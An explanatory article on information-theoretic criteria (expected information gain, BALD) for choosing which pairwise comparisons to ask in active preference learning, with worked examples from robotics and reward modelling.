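# Mutual information and entropy criteria for choosing preference comparisons

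## What is being learned when a person compares two options?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person values from their choices. The system shows two options, the person picks one, and the system revises its estimate of the person's values. Roboticists use it to fit a robot's behaviour to its owner, and AI developers use it to train language models to give answers that people like. Answering takes time, so active preference learning studies how the system should choose which options to show. One of its main approaches is to use information theory to score each possible question by how much its answer should reveal about the person's values, then ask the question with the highest score.

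### The learning loop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates and must learn how fast its owner would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Most people couldn't name the speed they want, but they could watch two motions and say which they liked better.

Suppose that the owner's ideal speed is 2, 5 or 8 metres per second and that the robot starts with a probability of one third on each. This starting distribution is the prior. The unknown ideal speed is the reward parameter, written w (in realistic problems, w is a list of numbers). It determines the reward function, which gives every option a number, higher for options the person likes more. Let the reward of a speed be minus its distance from the ideal. For an owner whose ideal is 2, moving at 3 has a reward of −1 and moving at 7 has a reward of −5, so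 the reward gap between the two options is 4.

The robot shows its owner a motion at 3 and a motion at 7, and the owner picks 3. People make mistakes, so the answer does not rule anything out. An owner whose ideal is 8 might still pick 3 about 2% of the time. Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying the prior probability of each w by the probability that a person with that w would give this answer, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

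| Ideal speed (w) | Prior | Chance of picking 3 over 7 | Posterior after the answer "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.333 | 0.982 | 0.655 |
| 5 m/s | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 8 m/s | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

The last column is the posterior, the learner's probability distribution over w given the answers so far. An ideal of 8 is now very unlikely, while 5 is as likely as before, because a person whose ideal is 5 would have been equally likely to choose either option. The posterior becomes the prior for the next comparison.

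Scientists run the same loop in other fields, such as psychology and neuroscience. In their review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note that it usually works better than fixing a list of experiments in advance, because each choice can draw on earlier results. Ideally, a learner would plan its whole sequence of questions at once. But this is computationally intractable in general, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, so in practice learners are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question and ignore the ones after it.

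The prior need not be flat. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations of a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup or a utensil across a cluttered workspace. Demonstrations mislead wherever the person was not paying attention, for instance to how close the cup came to a bystander. They therefore flatten the prior for those aspects of the task, keep it where the teaching was good, and hold it near zero for objects that have nothing to do with the task. In simulation, this corrected prior beat the uncorrected one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the motions that the robot ranked highest. Both versions chose their questions by the same information score. A poor prior can thus waste the first few questions, and a person may answer only a few.

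### From rewards to choices

Most work in the field uses a linear reward. The designer describes each option by a list of features, which are measurable aspects of it, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In one scene that Merker and colleagues simulate, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and the features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a human and how upright the cup stays. The weights are the reward parameters w. A person who cares a lot about the laptop and little about the table has a large weight on the distance to the laptop and a small weight on the height above the table.

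With a linear reward, the reward gap between two options is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. If both motions pass the laptop at the same distance, that feature cancels and the answer gives no direct evidence about its weight. Each comparison therefore gives evidence about a particular combination of the weights, which the learner determines by choosing the pair.

Language models fit the same template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a reward model as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes for a prompt and a response. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of these features, compared with four in the coffee scene. Nobody picked them by hand, and it is hard to say what each one means, but the mathematics of the comparison is the same.

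What remains is the link from the reward gap to the person's answer. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

The gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The number β, the choice consistency, expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person flips a coin whatever the options are, and as β grows towards infinity the person stops making errors. With β = 1 the rule gives these probabilities:

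| Reward gap (A minus B) | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

People make more errors when the options' rewards are closer together, which matches ordinary experience. For more than two options, the rule becomes a softmax, in which the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of β times its reward, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options.

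The formula limits what a learner can infer from comparisons in two ways. Only the gap appears in it, so adding the same amount to every option's reward changes no probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that pairwise data can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level. A learner can find out that someone prefers tea to coffee without finding out whether they like either. The scale is ambiguous too, because β and the gap enter only as a product. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a person with weak preferences who chooses carefully from one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. Researchers deal with this by convention. Merker and colleagues, for example, cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

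Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues (2012) tested a rule of this kind on real people in *Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation*. They paid online workers to pick which of two pictures had more dots. Their model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that assumes bell-curve errors, matched the 1,200 answers well. But when the pictures had nearly equal numbers of dots, workers picked the left one only about 40% of the time, a bias that no function of the gap alone can reproduce. The task also differs from stating a preference because it has a correct answer. Other models of human error exist, and the choice of model affects which question looks best.

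### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A learner needs a measure of its own uncertainty to compare how much different questions would teach it. The usual measure is entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities p is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), measured in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, which is also the number of error-free yes-or-no answers needed to single one out. Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability.

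An answer to a two-way comparison has just two possibilities, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Its entropy is the binary entropy function:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the answer is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and 0.14 bits at p = 0.98. The curve is quite flat near the middle and steep near the ends, so an answer has to become very predictable before its entropy gets close to zero.

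The same measure applies to the robot's uncertainty about w. Three equally likely ideal speeds have an entropy of 1.58 bits. After the owner picks 3 over 7, the posterior entropy is 1.00 bits, so that answer gave 0.58 bits of information.

### Why the questions must be chosen

The expected information gain from a two-way answer, meaning the average drop in the entropy of the posterior, is at most one bit. An answer that the learner could already predict adds nothing, and a two-way answer is least predictable at 50–50, where its entropy is one bit. A single answer can still provide more than one bit. If one of eight equally likely hypotheses predicts "A" for certain and the other seven predict "B", the answer "A" identifies the correct hypothesis and provides 3 bits. But the probability of "A" is only one in eight, and the average gain over both answers is 0.54 bits.

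An answer gives the full bit only if the question splits the learner's probability in half and the person never errs. Many questions give far less. If the robot had asked about 9 against 10 metres per second, all three possible owners would have preferred 9 by the same gap of 1. Either answer would have multiplied all three probabilities by the same factor, leaving the posterior unchanged, so the robot would have learned zero bits. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 also gives little information, and Bıyık and colleagues use this pair as a warning, because no real owner can tell the two speeds apart. The question cuts the range from 0 to 10 exactly in half, so an owner who never made mistakes would give the full bit if every speed in the range were equally likely to be the ideal. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and the three ideal speeds above, however, the answer gives about 0.005 bits.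 The robot would need more than a hundred such answers to learn as much as it did from comparing 3 with 7.

A learner might still succeed with random pairs, given enough of them. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many it would need when people make no errors. In their setting, each item is a known point in d-dimensional space, the person is an unknown point in the same space, and the person prefers whichever item is nearer. The goal is to recover the person's complete ranking of the items.

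Without a map, 100 items have 100! possible rankings, and identifying one takes at least 525 comparisons at one bit each. On a two-dimensional map, only about 12 million rankings are geometrically possible, so the minimum falls to 24 comparisons. If the learner draws pairs at random from the 4,950 available, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that the chance of having identified the ranking is at most one half even after 3,500 comparisons. Averaged over those comparisons, the roughly 24 bits needed to identify the ranking come to less than 0.007 bits per comparison.

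Each comparison divides the map along a line, and the answer shows which side the person is on. After a few dozen comparisons, the answers confine the person to a small cell. Nearly all the remaining lines miss that cell, so those comparisons are redundant because the earlier answers imply their results. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm asks only about pairs whose answer is still open, and on average it needs a number of comparisons proportional to d log n for n items in d dimensions. They compare this to an eye test, in which an optician finds the right prescription among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions.

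These results make choosing pairs look especially good because they require a complete and exact ranking. A robot that needs only a roughly correct w could stop much earlier, even with random pairs. For some awkward layouts of the items, no method can guarantee fewer than about n comparisons. Still, choosing pairs also helped in the dot-counting experiment, where people made mistakes. Pfeiffer and colleagues ran six trials with pairs chosen by an information score and six with random pairs, collecting 100 answers per trial to rank 12 pictures. The chosen pairs reduced uncertainty and improved the ranking faster, though they were harder and workers got more of them wrong.

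### Where the idea came from

Scoring an experiment by its expected information long predates work on preferences in machine learning. In 1956 the statistician Lindley adapted entropy, which Claude Shannon had devised for communication, to measure how much an experimenter learns from an experiment, given what they knew beforehand. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. That distinction still matters for a robot, which eventually has to act on what it learns.

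MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied the approach to learning machines that choose their own data. MacKay showed that the score depends on what one wants information *about*, and derived three criteria from three answers to that question. MacKay also identified what may be their main weakness, which is that they assume the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. In preference learning, this means assuming that the features include everything the person cares about and that the person makes errors in the way the choice rule describes. Kirsch (2022) found that many newer scores, including some from outside Bayesian statistics, can be reduced to a couple of quantities that Lindley and MacKay already knew in principle.

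*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) used expected information to decide which players should meet in a tournament, and compared this method on simulated data with random pairings and with a system used in tournament chess. A game between two players has the same mathematical form as a choice between two options, with playing strength in place of reward. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) then applied expected information to preferences by treating "is A better than B?" as a yes-or-no classification problem about the pair. Bıyık and colleagues applied it to robots in 2019, and Merker and colleagues still use the formula from that work to choose each question.

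## Why can uncertainty about rewards be measured through predicted answers?

A useful answer leaves the learner less uncertain about w, so a comparison can be scored by measuring the uncertainty about w before and after the answer. Researchers usually calculate the same score from the learner's uncertainty about the *answer* instead, which tends to be much easier.

### The drop in uncertainty about w

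The expected information gain (EIG) of a comparison is the entropy of w now, minus the entropy that the learner expects w to have once the person has answered:

EIG = H(w) − average over answers y of H(w | y)

Here H(w) is the entropy of the current posterior, and H(w | y) is the entropy of the posterior after the answer y. The average weights each answer by the probability that the learner currently gives it. The difference between H(w) and this average is the mutual information between w and the answer.

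A learner that considers only two values of w, w₁ and w₂, and thinks them equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In this example, option A's reward is 4 higher than option B's under w₁ and 4 lower under w₂. With β = 1, a person picks A 98.2% of the time under w₁ and 1.8% of the time under w₂. If the person picks A, the probability of w₁ rises to 0.982 and the entropy falls to 0.13 bits. If the person picks B, the probability of w₂ rises to 0.982 and the entropy falls by the same amount. The EIG is therefore 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits.

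The definition needs an average because a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.9 on w₁, which is an entropy of 0.469 bits. The more likely answer, A, would reduce the entropy to 0.021 bits. But if the person picks B, the probability of w₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.858 and the entropy rises to 0.588 bits. Answer B is still valuable because it shows that the learner was probably wrong. Averaged over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, the entropy after the question is 0.086 bits, so the EIG is 0.383 bits. This average gain is never negative.

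In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) describe a justification for this measure of a question's value. The learner states a probability for each value of w, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. It does best, on average, by stating its actual beliefs. In the example with two equally likely values, its score is −1 before the answer and averages −0.13 afterwards, an improvement of 0.87. The expected improvement always equals the EIG if people choose as the learner's model assumes. If they don't, a question can have a high EIG but provide little information, because the learner uses its model of human error both to predict the answer and to update its beliefs about w.

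### From parameters to answers

The easier calculation follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. The probability that w is the true parameter *and* the person gives the answer y can be written in two ways:

p(w) × p(y | w) = p(y) × p(w | y)

Here p(y) is the learner's prediction of the answer, averaged over all values of w. Dividing both sides by p(w) × p(y) gives

p(y | w) / p(y) = p(w | y) / p(w)

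For every combination of w and y, the factor by which the answer y changes the probability of w (the right-hand side) equals the factor by which knowing w would change the probability of y (the left-hand side).

Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over all the combinations, weighting each by its probability. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), so the right-hand side becomes the entropy of w minus its expected entropy after the answer, which is the definition of EIG. By the same reasoning, the left-hand side becomes the entropy of the answer minus its expected entropy once w is known:

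EIG = H(y) − average over w of H(y | w)

The first term, the predicted-answer entropy, measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second, the expected answer noise, measures how uncertain the answer would remain if the learner knew w. Bıyık and colleagues describe these as the robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty. An answer may be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the person's values, or because the person answers erratically. Only the first kind of unpredictability can give information about w, so the formula subtracts the expected answer noise.

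In the example with two equally likely values, the learner predicts A with probability 0.5, so the predicted-answer entropy is 1 bit. A person with either value of w would answer with 98.2% reliability, so the expected answer noise is 0.13 bits. The difference is again 0.87 bits.

That example is so symmetrical that the same two numbers appear in both calculations, which could make the agreement look like a coincidence. The lopsided version, with a probability of 0.9 on w₁, is a better check. This table holds the probability of each combination:

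| | Person picks A | Person picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (gap +4) | 0.884 | 0.016 | 0.900 |
| w₂ (gap −4) | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.886 | 0.114 | 1.000 |

The definition of EIG uses the columns. Each column, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior after one of the answers, and subtracting the expected posterior entropy from the prior entropy gives 0.469 − 0.086 = 0.383 bits. The answer form uses the rows. The bottom row is the learner's prediction, with an entropy of 0.513 bits, and each row above it, once rescaled, has an entropy of 0.130 bits. The difference is also 0.513 − 0.130 = 0.383 bits.

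Because mutual information is symmetric, EIG is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from observing the parameters, as Rainforth and colleagues point out. Telling the learner the true w would reduce its uncertainty about the coming answer by 0.383 bits on average, the same amount by which the answer reduces its uncertainty about w.

The same method works for the plate-carrying robot, which had three equally likely ideal speeds and asked its owner to compare 3 with 7 metres per second. The robot predicts a 50–50 answer, so the predicted-answer entropy is 1 bit. An owner whose ideal is 2 or 8 would answer with 0.13 bits of noise, and an owner whose ideal is 5 would choose either speed with equal probability, which is 1 bit of noise. The average noise is 0.42 bits, leaving an EIG of 0.58 bits. This matches the drop in the entropy of w from 1.58 to 1.00 bits.

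### The third form

EIG can also be written as an average distance between predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. For one value of w, the divergence of its answer distribution from the learner's average prediction is

KL(w) = sum over answers y of p(y | w) × log₂( p(y | w) / p(y) )

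The EIG is the average of this quantity over w. With two equally likely values of w, the divergence for w₁ is 0.982 × log₂(0.982/0.5) + 0.018 × log₂(0.018/0.5), or 0.87 bits. The divergence for w₂ is the same, so the EIG is also 0.87 bits.

In the lopsided example, the learner's prediction is already close to what w₁ implies, so the divergence is only 0.098 bits for w₁, compared with 2.945 bits for w₂. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 again gives 0.383 bits, about three quarters of which comes from w₂, the value the learner thinks unlikely. A comparison can therefore score well mainly because its answer could reveal that the learner favors the wrong value of w.

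Abdulsamad and colleagues list this form alongside another, the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. The divergence is never negative for any single answer. When the person in the lopsided example unexpectedly picks B, the entropy of w rises by 0.12 bits, but the posterior diverges from the prior by 2.29 bits. The two measures give different values for that answer, but their averages over both answers are equal, so they rank questions identically.

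In their work on robots, Bıyık and colleagues define the score using the entropy of w but calculate it as an average log-ratio of answer probabilities, which is the KL form written out. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) does the same for a harder problem, in which the answers come from several people with different rewards and the learner doesn't know who gave which answer.

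### Why the answer form is easier to compute

Either calculation is easy to do by hand with two hypotheses, but the entropy of w is hard to compute directly when w is a list of many continuous weights. A learner could divide the space of weights into a grid and compute the entropy over its cells, but with ten values per weight, four weights need 10,000 cells and fifteen need a quadrillion. Houlsby and colleagues note that the alternatives also have problems. Estimates of entropy from random samples tend to be biased, and approximating the posterior by a bell curve gives the entropy of the approximation rather than of the posterior itself.

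Continuous entropy also depends on the choice of units. If the robot thinks every ideal speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In kilometres per second, the range is 0 to 0.01 and the entropy is −6.6 bits. The units cancel in the difference between two entropies, so the EIG is well defined, but the learner has to estimate two large numbers accurately to get a small difference right. The answer form avoids this problem because the answer to a two-way comparison is A or B whatever form w takes, so each entropy in the formula is the binary entropy of a single probability.

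Houlsby and colleagues had a stronger reason to avoid the entropy of w. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which treats it as an unknown function over all possible options instead of a weighted sum of chosen features. Such a function has infinitely many values, so w is infinite-dimensional and the parameter form becomes poorly defined. But the answer to any one comparison depends on a single number, the reward gap between its two options, so the learner needs only that gap's posterior distribution.

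The answer form also requires fewer posterior updates. To use the definition directly, a learner must compute the posterior that would follow from each possible answer to each candidate question. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs with two answers each, so choosing one question would take 9,900 hypothetical posteriors. The answer form uses only the current posterior, which the learner computes once and applies to every candidate. This matters when a person is waiting for the next question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier robot study raised concerns about how slow the system was.

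The two forms are equal only if the posterior is exact. With an approximate posterior they can give different scores, and Houlsby and colleagues found signs that this difference matters. They compared their method with the Informative Vector Machine, an earlier method for Gaussian processes that calculates the entropy of w and has to approximate the posterior again for each possible answer. On a classification problem with a cluster of noisy points, the Informative Vector Machine kept choosing points of one class from the cluster, which reduced its calculated entropy quickly but artificially. It also did worse on some problems with little noise, even though it had access to the labels before choosing. The two methods also approximated the posterior differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

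Measuring uncertainty through predicted answers loses some of its advantage when a question has many possible answers. Myers and colleagues asked people to rank several options, and six options have 720 possible rankings, so they had to sample from the rankings instead of summing over all of them.

### What "disagreement" means in BALD

Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It computes EIG as predicted-answer entropy minus expected answer noise and picks the question with the largest difference. "Disagreement" here means that the values of w the learner still considers plausible predict different answers, not that different people disagree.

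The next table shows the score for five comparisons. In each, β = 1 and w has two equally likely values. Entropies are in bits.

| Gap under w₁ | Gap under w₂ | Predicted-answer entropy | Expected answer noise | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| +4 | −4 | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.870 |
| +4 | +4 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| +4 | +0.5 | 0.717 | 0.543 | 0.174 |

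The first comparison is a known near-tie, with a gap of about zero under every plausible w. The learner can't predict the answer, but both answers are about equally likely under every plausible w, so observing one would teach it nothing about w and the comparison scores zero. The fourth comparison is known to be clear-cut and also scores zero, because the same answer is very likely under every plausible w.

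The second and third comparisons are contested, meaning that different plausible values of w favour different options. The learner's prediction is 50–50 in both, but one gives about twenty times as much information as the other. The less informative one has gaps of ±0.5, so a person with either value of w would often pick the worse option, and the answer is only weak evidence of which value is right. A comparison scores high only if different values of w make different answers very likely.

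In the last row, both values of w favour A, but one gives it a probability of 98% and the other 62%. An answer of B would therefore be strong evidence for the second value, and the comparison gives four times as much information as the one with gaps of ±0.5, where the two values favour different options. In BALD, hypotheses disagree when they give the answer different probabilities, even if they favour the same option. The KL form makes this precise, because it is zero only if every plausible w predicts the same probability.

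This is why the robot would learn nothing from asking whether its owner prefers 9 or 10 metres per second, even though its three hypotheses describe very different owners.

### Looking one question ahead

Always asking the comparison with the highest EIG is a greedy rule, because it ignores later questions. Some researchers plan further ahead. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), for example, uses a neural network to choose each experiment, aiming to maximise the information from the whole sequence. Published claims differ on whether the greedy rule has a guarantee.

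In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for choosing questions greedily by information gain. Their theorem implies that this method collects at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it may ask about three times as many questions. However, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that no guarantee is known when each question can depend on earlier answers. It cites *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which also states that information gain has no such guarantee. The whole 2019 team wrote the 2020 paper with one new co-author.

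The 2019 proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a question adds less information the more questions the learner has already asked. As Myers and colleagues explain, this property holds if the learner fixes all its questions in advance, but the guarantee for adaptive questioning requires diminishing returns after each possible answer. The lopsided example violates that condition. The first comparison has an EIG of 0.383 bits. If the person unexpectedly picks B, the learner becomes less sure of w, which raises the EIG of a second comparison with the same gaps to 0.491 bits.

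Greedy questioning has performance guarantees in special cases. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite one for error-free answers. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, greedy questioning needs on average at most about eight times as many questions as the best plan. They also constructed problems in which greedy information gain does far worse than the best plan when the aim is to identify the group containing the true hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. For noisy answers, *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that the greedy rule is near-optimal in some problems if the noise meets a certain condition, and gives examples in which the rule picks uninformative questions when the condition fails.

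## How is the score calculated for one pair?

Because a person's choice between A and B depends on w only through the reward gap, the learner can score a pair using just the posterior distribution of that one number. For a two-way comparison, the score is

EIG = h(average chance of choosing A) − average of h(chance of choosing A)

Both averages run over the plausible gaps, and h is the binary entropy function. A pair's score depends only on its distribution of gaps.

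Sampling can compute the two averages for almost any model of rewards and human error. A computer can also calculate them almost instantly with a formula, but only if both the gap's posterior and the person's errors follow bell curves.

### Sampling from the posterior

In their 2019 work on robots, Bıyık and colleagues replace the posterior with a finite list of plausible values of w. Choosing one question takes five steps:

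1. Draw M values of w from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the reward gap under each of the M values and convert it into a probability for each answer.
3. Average the M probabilities of each answer y to get the learner's prediction, p̄(y).
4. Compute the score as (1/M) × the sum, over both answers and all M values of w, of p(y | w) × log₂( p(y | w) / p̄(y) ).
5. Ask about the pair with the highest score, then update the posterior and draw new values.

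Step 4 uses the KL form of EIG. The predicted-answer entropy minus the expected answer noise gives the same score when both are computed over the same M values.

Suppose that a robot carrying coffee is considering two motions. Motion A passes 4 units farther from the laptop than motion B, but 3 units lower over the table. The reward gap is then 4 × the laptop weight − 3 × the height weight. With β = 1 and only four sampled values of w, the calculation looks like this:

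| Laptop weight | Height weight | Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Entropy of the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.964 | 0.222 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.870 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.956 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.168 | 0.653 |
| Average | | | 0.656 | 0.597 |

The average prediction of 0.656 has an entropy of 0.928 bits. Subtracting the average answer noise of 0.597 bits leaves a score of 0.33 bits.

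After a few answers the posterior has no standard shape, so drawing values from it takes some care. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights. At each step the algorithm proposes a small change to w. It always accepts a change that makes w more probable and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, so over time the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Neighbouring points on the walk are similar, so a thousand points from it can provide much less information than a thousand independent draws. For the harder problem of several people with different rewards, Bıyık ran 100 separate walks of 200 steps and kept only the last point of each.

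The amount of computation needed for scoring is proportional to the number of candidate pairs times M. Bıyık's simulations searched a fixed list of 500,000 random pairs, with the features of every motion computed in advance. With 1,000 sampled values of w, that would require computing 500 million reward gaps per question, each a short sum. Searching over all possible motions instead of a fixed list can be much slower. In one of Bıyık's user studies, which did this with an older score, each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

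The list of candidates can also become too long to search. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, design questionnaires in which each question may show any subset of the available products. Twenty products make 190 pairs, but more than a million subsets of two or more. They therefore sort the questions by size, divide them into blocks and score one representative of each block. They then draw most further candidates from the block whose representative scored best, and the rest from the other blocks.

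### What goes wrong with few samples

Using too few samples makes the score too low on average. With M = 1, the average prediction is the same as the single sampled prediction, so every pair scores zero. With larger M, the average prediction still differs from the true average by a random amount. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, these errors lower the prediction's entropy on average, while the estimate of the answer noise is unbiased. For a large number of independent samples, the shortfall is at most about 0.72/M bits, or 0.007 bits with 100 samples. It is largest for pairs on which the sampled values of w disagree sharply, which are the pairs most useful to the learner.

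Random error is usually the bigger problem, because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M. When a learner picks the highest of 500,000 estimated scores, it is likely to pick a pair whose score is overestimated by chance. Using the same samples for every pair helps, because similar pairs then share much of the error.

Fukuda and Inoue reuse their samples from one question to the next instead of drawing fresh ones. After each answer, they weight every sampled value, or particle, by the probability it gave to that answer, then redraw the list according to these weights. This is fast. However, redrawing only copies existing particles, so the number of distinct values can fall but never rise. If only one value survived, every question would score zero, even if the learner should still be uncertain.

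### Gaussian processes and the preference kernel

Sampling takes little computation for a linear reward because one sampled list of weights gives the reward of every option. A Gaussian process has no such list, so the learner would have to sample the rewards of each pair of options many times. Houlsby and colleagues avoided sampling by deriving a formula for the score.

A Gaussian process consists of a kernel and a best guess for each option's reward. The kernel, k(u, v), is the covariance between the rewards of options u and v. It is usually high for similar options, so learning that a person likes one option raises the estimated rewards of options similar to it.

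If the rewards follow a Gaussian process, so do the gaps between them. Houlsby and colleagues worked out the kernel for gaps, which they call the preference kernel. The covariance between the gap of the pair (u, v) and the gap of the pair (u′, v′) is

k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

Setting the two pairs equal gives the variance of a single gap, k(u, u) + k(v, v) − 2k(u, v). Suppose the reward of every speed for the plate-carrying robot starts with a variance of 1, and the rewards of two speeds d metres per second apart have covariance exp(−d²/8). The reward gap between speeds of 3 and 7 has a variance of 1.73. The gap between 4.9 and 5.1 has a variance of only 0.01, because the high covariance means the two rewards are probably nearly equal.

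The kernel also determines how an answer about one pair affects predictions about others. In this example, the gap between 3 and 7 has a correlation of 0.99 with the gap between 3.5 and 6.5, so the robot would gain little by asking about both. Swapping the options in a pair flips the sign of its gap, so the chances of preferring A to B and of preferring B to A add up to 1.

### The closed form

Houlsby and colleagues also replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the probit model, which assumes that a person perceives each reward with a bell-curve error and picks whichever option seems better. The chance of choosing A is Φ(gap), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The gap is in units of the standard deviation of the two errors combined.

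The score then takes four steps:

1. From the posterior, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap.
2. Compute the predicted-answer entropy, h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))).
3. Compute the expected answer noise, C/√(σ² + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²))), where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04.
4. Subtract the answer noise from the predicted-answer entropy.

Step 2 is exact if the gap's posterior is a bell curve. The person picks A when the gap plus the error is above zero. When two independent variables each follow a bell curve, their sum does too, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

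Step 3 is an approximation, because the average of h(Φ(gap)) has no exact formula. The curve h(Φ(x)) is shaped much like a bell, with a peak of 1 bit at x = 0. Houlsby and colleagues expanded its logarithm around zero and kept the terms up to x², which gives exp(−x²/(π ln 2)). This approximation is never off by more than 0.003 bits. Averaging it over the gap's posterior means integrating the product of two bell curves, and that integral has a standard formula.

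Take a pair whose gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The learner's estimate favours A but is very uncertain. The average chance of choosing A is Φ(2/√10) = Φ(0.63) = 0.74, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. The expected answer noise is 0.33 × 0.82 = 0.27 bits, so the pair scores 0.83 − 0.27 = 0.56 bits. If earlier answers had reduced the standard deviation to 1, with the same mean, the score would be only 0.12 bits.

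The small error in step 3 can produce impossible values. If the gap is known to be exactly 2.05, the true score is zero, but the formula gives −0.003 bits. This hardly matters in practice, since a learner would not choose such a pair while higher-scoring ones remain.

For most kernels used in practice, the score also varies smoothly with the options. A learner can therefore start from one pair and adjust its options step by step to raise the score, instead of working through a fixed list.

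### How much the approximations cost

The formula assumes the gap's posterior is a bell curve, which is only approximately true after the first answer. An answer of "A" makes large negative gaps much less likely and barely changes large positive ones, so the posterior becomes lopsided. The learner then has to approximate it with a bell curve, commonly by the Laplace method or expectation propagation. The Laplace method centres the bell curve on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation approximates the effect of each answer separately and revises these approximations until they stop changing. This is slower than the Laplace method but usually more accurate.

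Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information these shortcuts lose. They used each fast method to choose a data point, then used a slow, thorough simulation to compare that point's information gain with that of the best point available. The bell-shaped entropy formula lost only about 0.2% of the available information, while expectation propagation lost about 7.5% and the Laplace method about 41%. Adding the entropy formula to either of these methods did not noticeably change the loss. Most of the loss therefore comes from approximating the posterior rather than from the formula for the score.

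These figures come from a single medical dataset, where the task was to classify cases rather than predict preferences. They also measure the loss on one choice at a time, and the loss over a whole series of questions may be different.

The kernel is another source of error. Houlsby and colleagues kept its settings fixed throughout their experiments, and suggest that this may be why their method sometimes did badly on the first few data points. They write that in practice it is usually enough to pick the first few points at random and tune the settings on those.

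### Mini-golf and vibrations

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) used the formula to teach a robot a version of mini-golf. Each of ten people privately gave eight targets different scores, then compared pairs of shots. The robot did not know where the targets were and had to learn the reward from the speed and angle of the shot. A Gaussian process can favour a target in the middle of the robot's range, whereas a linear reward in these two features is always highest at the edge.

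Each participant answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test. They also rated the shot that each method ended up recommending:

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

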